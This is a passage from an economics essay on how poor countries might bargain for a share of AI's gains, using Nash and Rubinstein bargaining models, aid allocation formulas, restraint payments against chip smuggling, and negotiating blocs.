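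None of these measures covers power. Forethought describes a future in which people in middle powers become very rich while their countries lose economic weight relative to the United States. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's over ten years, although China would become over a thousand times richer.

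Low relative income can hurt poor people directly when richer foreigners bid up the price of food and fuel. A family that sells nothing the foreigners want could end up worse off even after a small benefit-sharing payment. For most other purposes, an extra $48 is as useful to a Zambian whether or not a German gets $2,350.

### Why need weakens a bargainer

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two sides will divide a gain. Under this rule, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their benefits, each measured against having no deal.

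Suppose a rich payer and a smaller state can share $100. The payer values every dollar equally because the sum is trivial to it. The state has logarithmic utility, meaning that each 1% increase in its wealth is worth the same to it. If the state starts with wealth w and receives x, the split maximises:

(ln(w + x) − ln w) × (100 − x)

| State's wealth before the deal | What it receives | Wealth afterwards, relative to before |
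|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 49 | 1.05 times |
| 100 | About 45 | 1.45 times |
| 10 | About 34 | 4.4 times |
| 1 | About 23 | 24 times |

The poorer state gets less because it has more to lose if talks fail. If a state with wealth of 10 concedes a dollar from an even split, its benefit from the deal falls by about 0.9% and the payer's rises by 2%, so the product of the two benefits increases. The state keeps conceding until the two percentages are equal, when its share is about 34. For a state with wealth of 100, the first dollar conceded reduces its benefit by about 1.6%, so it stops much sooner.

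The poorer state's need reduces its payment but also makes each dollar more valuable to it. By its own standards, it still benefits far more from the deal than the wealthier state does, since its wealth more than quadruples.

This effect is small when the payment is small relative to the country's wealth. The government of a country with a national income of $45 billion would have little reason, on these grounds, to accept a worse split of a few hundred million dollars. The effect becomes serious when the state is close to defaulting on its debts or running out of foreign currency, because its usable wealth is then close to zero.

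Impatience reduces a side's share even in small deals. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and delay is costly to both. When offers follow each other quickly, a side's share is roughly the other side's cost of delay divided by the sum of both sides' costs. If both can borrow at 4%, each gets half. If the state has to borrow at 12% instead, it gets 4 ÷ (4 + 12), or a quarter. In the chip-smuggling example, that would cut the payment it receives from $550 million to $325 million.

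Poor sellers are also easier to replace when many others can do the same work. According to *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, pay per task for people labelling AI training data in the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro halved after 2022, as the platform Remotasks moved projects to cheaper workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Venezuela. In March 2024 Remotasks shut down in Kenya and Nigeria. A payer that can choose between many similar ports has the same advantage over governments.

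If two states are equally useful to a government worried about chips, the poorer one may get more offers because it will accept a smaller payment. But poor states are seldom as useful as wealthier ones.

### Where the pattern fails

Poor mineral exporters are the clearest exception. In 2024 Chile mined about 5.3 million tonnes of copper and the Democratic Republic of Congo about 3.3 million. At $9,000 a tonne, a 10% tax borne by buyers would have raised about $240 per person in Chile and $27 in Congo. That is about 1.4% of income per head in Chile and 4% in Congo. Congo would gain a similar share of income from an export tax that captured the whole rise in the cobalt price. Its government collects only a tenth of that rise, so its main obstacle is its terms with mining companies rather than a lack of exports.

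Small transit hubs can gain a lot per person because they divide the payment among few people. Djibouti, a Red Sea country of a little over a million people, rents land to several powers for military bases. In 2014 the United States agreed to pay $63 million a year for its base there, about $55 per person, or roughly 1.6% of income. A $325 million restraint payment would be worth $325 per person to a hub of one million people but less than 25 cents per person to India.

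Populous countries make small payments per head, but they have a different advantage because companies want access to their customers, engineers and power grids. India gains from this despite its low average income. Ethiopia is also populous but has little of this leverage because its people can't yet afford AI services. Per-country quotas also disadvantage populous countries, as those in the American diffusion rule would have done.

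Rivalry between the United States and China could matter more than any of these. In the Nash example, suppose China has already offered a payment of 20 to the state with a wealth of 10. If that state rejected the American deal, it would then have 30 instead of 10, so the predicted American payment rises from 34 to about 53. That is more than the richer state gets without a rival offer.

There is good evidence that countries receive more aid when they are geopolitically valuable. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by an average of 59% while the country holds a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. The aid falls back when the country leaves the Council, which suggests that the increase is for its vote rather than its need.

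However, rivals don't compete for every country. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed offering better chip terms to India, Israel and Poland and using chips to win over what it called "geopolitical swing states". Countries with few customers and no strategic location are rarely swing states.

### Rules that would reverse the pattern

A fund can divide its money by any formula its members accept. The table shows the payment per person under four formulas, assuming the three invented countries share $1 billion a year and have 10 million, 40 million and 50 million people, from richest to poorest.

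| Rule | Income $50,000 | Income $5,000 | Income $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exports | $69 | $6.90 | $0.69 |
| World Bank formula, with invented ratings | $14 | $13 | $7 |
| Equal sum per head | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Population divided by income per head | $0.34 | $3.44 | $17.18 |

The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), targets them mainly through its eligibility rule, which normally requires an income below about $1,300 a head. Among eligible countries, its main formula multiplies population by the cube of a performance rating and by income per head raised to the power of −0.125. Under this formula, halving a country's income raises its allocation per person by only 9%, while raising its rating from 3 to 4 on the Bank's six-point scale more than doubles the allocation.

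The table's ratings for the three countries, 4.5, 4 and 3, assume that richer governments tend to score better. IDA would never include the richest country, but the result shows how a formula that rewards performance can pay the poorest people least. If all three had the same rating, the poorest country would get about $11 per person and the richest about $7.

The International Monetary Fund has divided money by a method closer to the export rule. In 2021 it created $650 billion of reserve assets called special drawing rights and divided them according to members' quotas, which largely reflect the size of their economies. The United States received about $113 billion, and all low-income countries together received about $21 billion. An AI fund that used the same method would send most of its money to the countries that already earn most of the income from AI.

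The International Seabed Authority has studied formulas closer to the need-based rule, in which a country's share depends on its population and how far its income falls below the world average. It has no royalties to divide yet, so its members haven't had to decide how much they are willing to give up.

Formulas could also divide the right to tax AI companies. Nayebi lists formulary allocation among the possible responses to AI's global supply chain. Under this method, governments add up a company's worldwide profit and divide it among countries for tax purposes, using measures such as sales, staff and assets. The choice of measure can greatly change a country's share. If a developer makes $10 billion in profit and a country has 1% of its users but 0.1% of its sales, the country could tax $100 million of that profit under a formula based on users, but only $10 million under one based on sales.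 Nayebi adds that efficient collection doesn't make the distribution fair, and that communities supplying labour, data or resources also need representation.

Rules that favour poor countries can reduce the payer's leverage. Suppose a smuggling route runs through a middle-income country that would gain $100 million a year by letting the trade continue. To make honesty worthwhile, the chance of detecting cheating must be at least $100 million divided by the payment, so a smaller payment requires a higher chance of detection.

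| Rule | Payment to the transit state | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exports | $276 million | 36% |
| World Bank formula | $523 million | 19% |
| Equal sum per head | $400 million | 25% |
| Population divided by income per head | $137 million | 73% |

The need-based rule pays the transit state barely enough to cover its costs, so the payer would have to catch nearly three-quarters of the cheating to deter it. The money sent to the other two countries buys no restraint under any rule. Promising the money unconditionally would leave the payer with no leverage over the transit state either.

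Separating payments for restraint from aid works better. The payer could spend $325 million on a restraint contract and divide the other $675 million by need. The poorest country would then receive about $11.60 per person, more than under the equal rule, and the transit state would still have a strong reason to keep its promise. To help countries with nothing to trade, the payer has to give up its leverage over the $675 million.

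Few governments are willing to pay it. Official aid fell from $224 billion in 2023 to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of donors' national income, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026). If governments fund restraint payments and chip deals from shrinking aid budgets, they will move money from poor countries to better-placed ones.

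Rich countries could also share AI's gains by offering work visas, which are worth most to people from the poorest countries. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* cites research by Michael Clemens and other economists comparing workers of the same age, sex and schooling inside and outside the United States. A worker from the median country in the study earns about four times as much in the United States as at home, and one from Yemen over 16 times as much. But a government can close this route quickly. Britain recruited over 220,000 foreign care workers after 2022 and stopped new overseas applications in mid-2025, when care homes and agencies still had over 100,000 vacancies.

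### Bargaining as a bloc

Poor countries could also try to improve their position by negotiating together. In the earlier example, a state whose wealth is 10 gets 34 from a deal worth 100. If it formed a bloc with nine similar states and they shared the proceeds equally, their combined wealth would be 100, and Nash's rule would predict a payment of about 45 for the bloc. The bloc would have less to fear from a failed deal because its ten members would share the loss.

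Split equally among the ten members, 45 gives each only 4.5, so the state that controls the smuggling route would do much better on its own. The bloc has to give it at least 34 to stay, which leaves about 11 for the other nine. Those nine gain a little for their support, provided the payer can't persuade that state to leave.

Blocs work best when several members control what buyers want. The waters of eight Pacific island states supply about half of the world's skipjack, the most commonly canned tuna. These states sell fishing companies access by the day under a common minimum price, so a fleet that refuses to pay one member can't simply move to a neighbour that charges less. Their combined income from fishing access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to nearly $500 million by the end of the decade.

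The payer might also accept a bloc. In the chip-smuggling example, paying one transit state when 60% of the trade reroutes leaves the payer $225 million better off. Suppose three states that together control every route negotiate as one, each with costs of $100 million, and win half of the gain. The payer gives them $650 million, and stopping the trade is worth $1,000 million to it, so it is $350 million better off. It can no longer play the three against each other, but it also doesn't have to worry about one holding out.

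ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, already covers most of the relevant routes. Its members include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as well as much poorer countries such as Laos and Myanmar. ASEAN could ask for a regional payment and reserve part of it for its poorer members. But it makes decisions by consensus, so any member that values its relations with China more than its share of the money could block the deal.

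Pooling money to build AI is much harder for poor countries than pooling their bargaining power. In an interview with Reed, Anton Leicht gave an estimate for a frontier model built by allied democracies that works out to about $125 billion a year. That is nearly three times the annual income of a country of 50 million people who earn $900 each. A bloc of low-income countries would do better to demand guaranteed access to models built elsewhere and spend its money on the electricity and engineers needed to use them.
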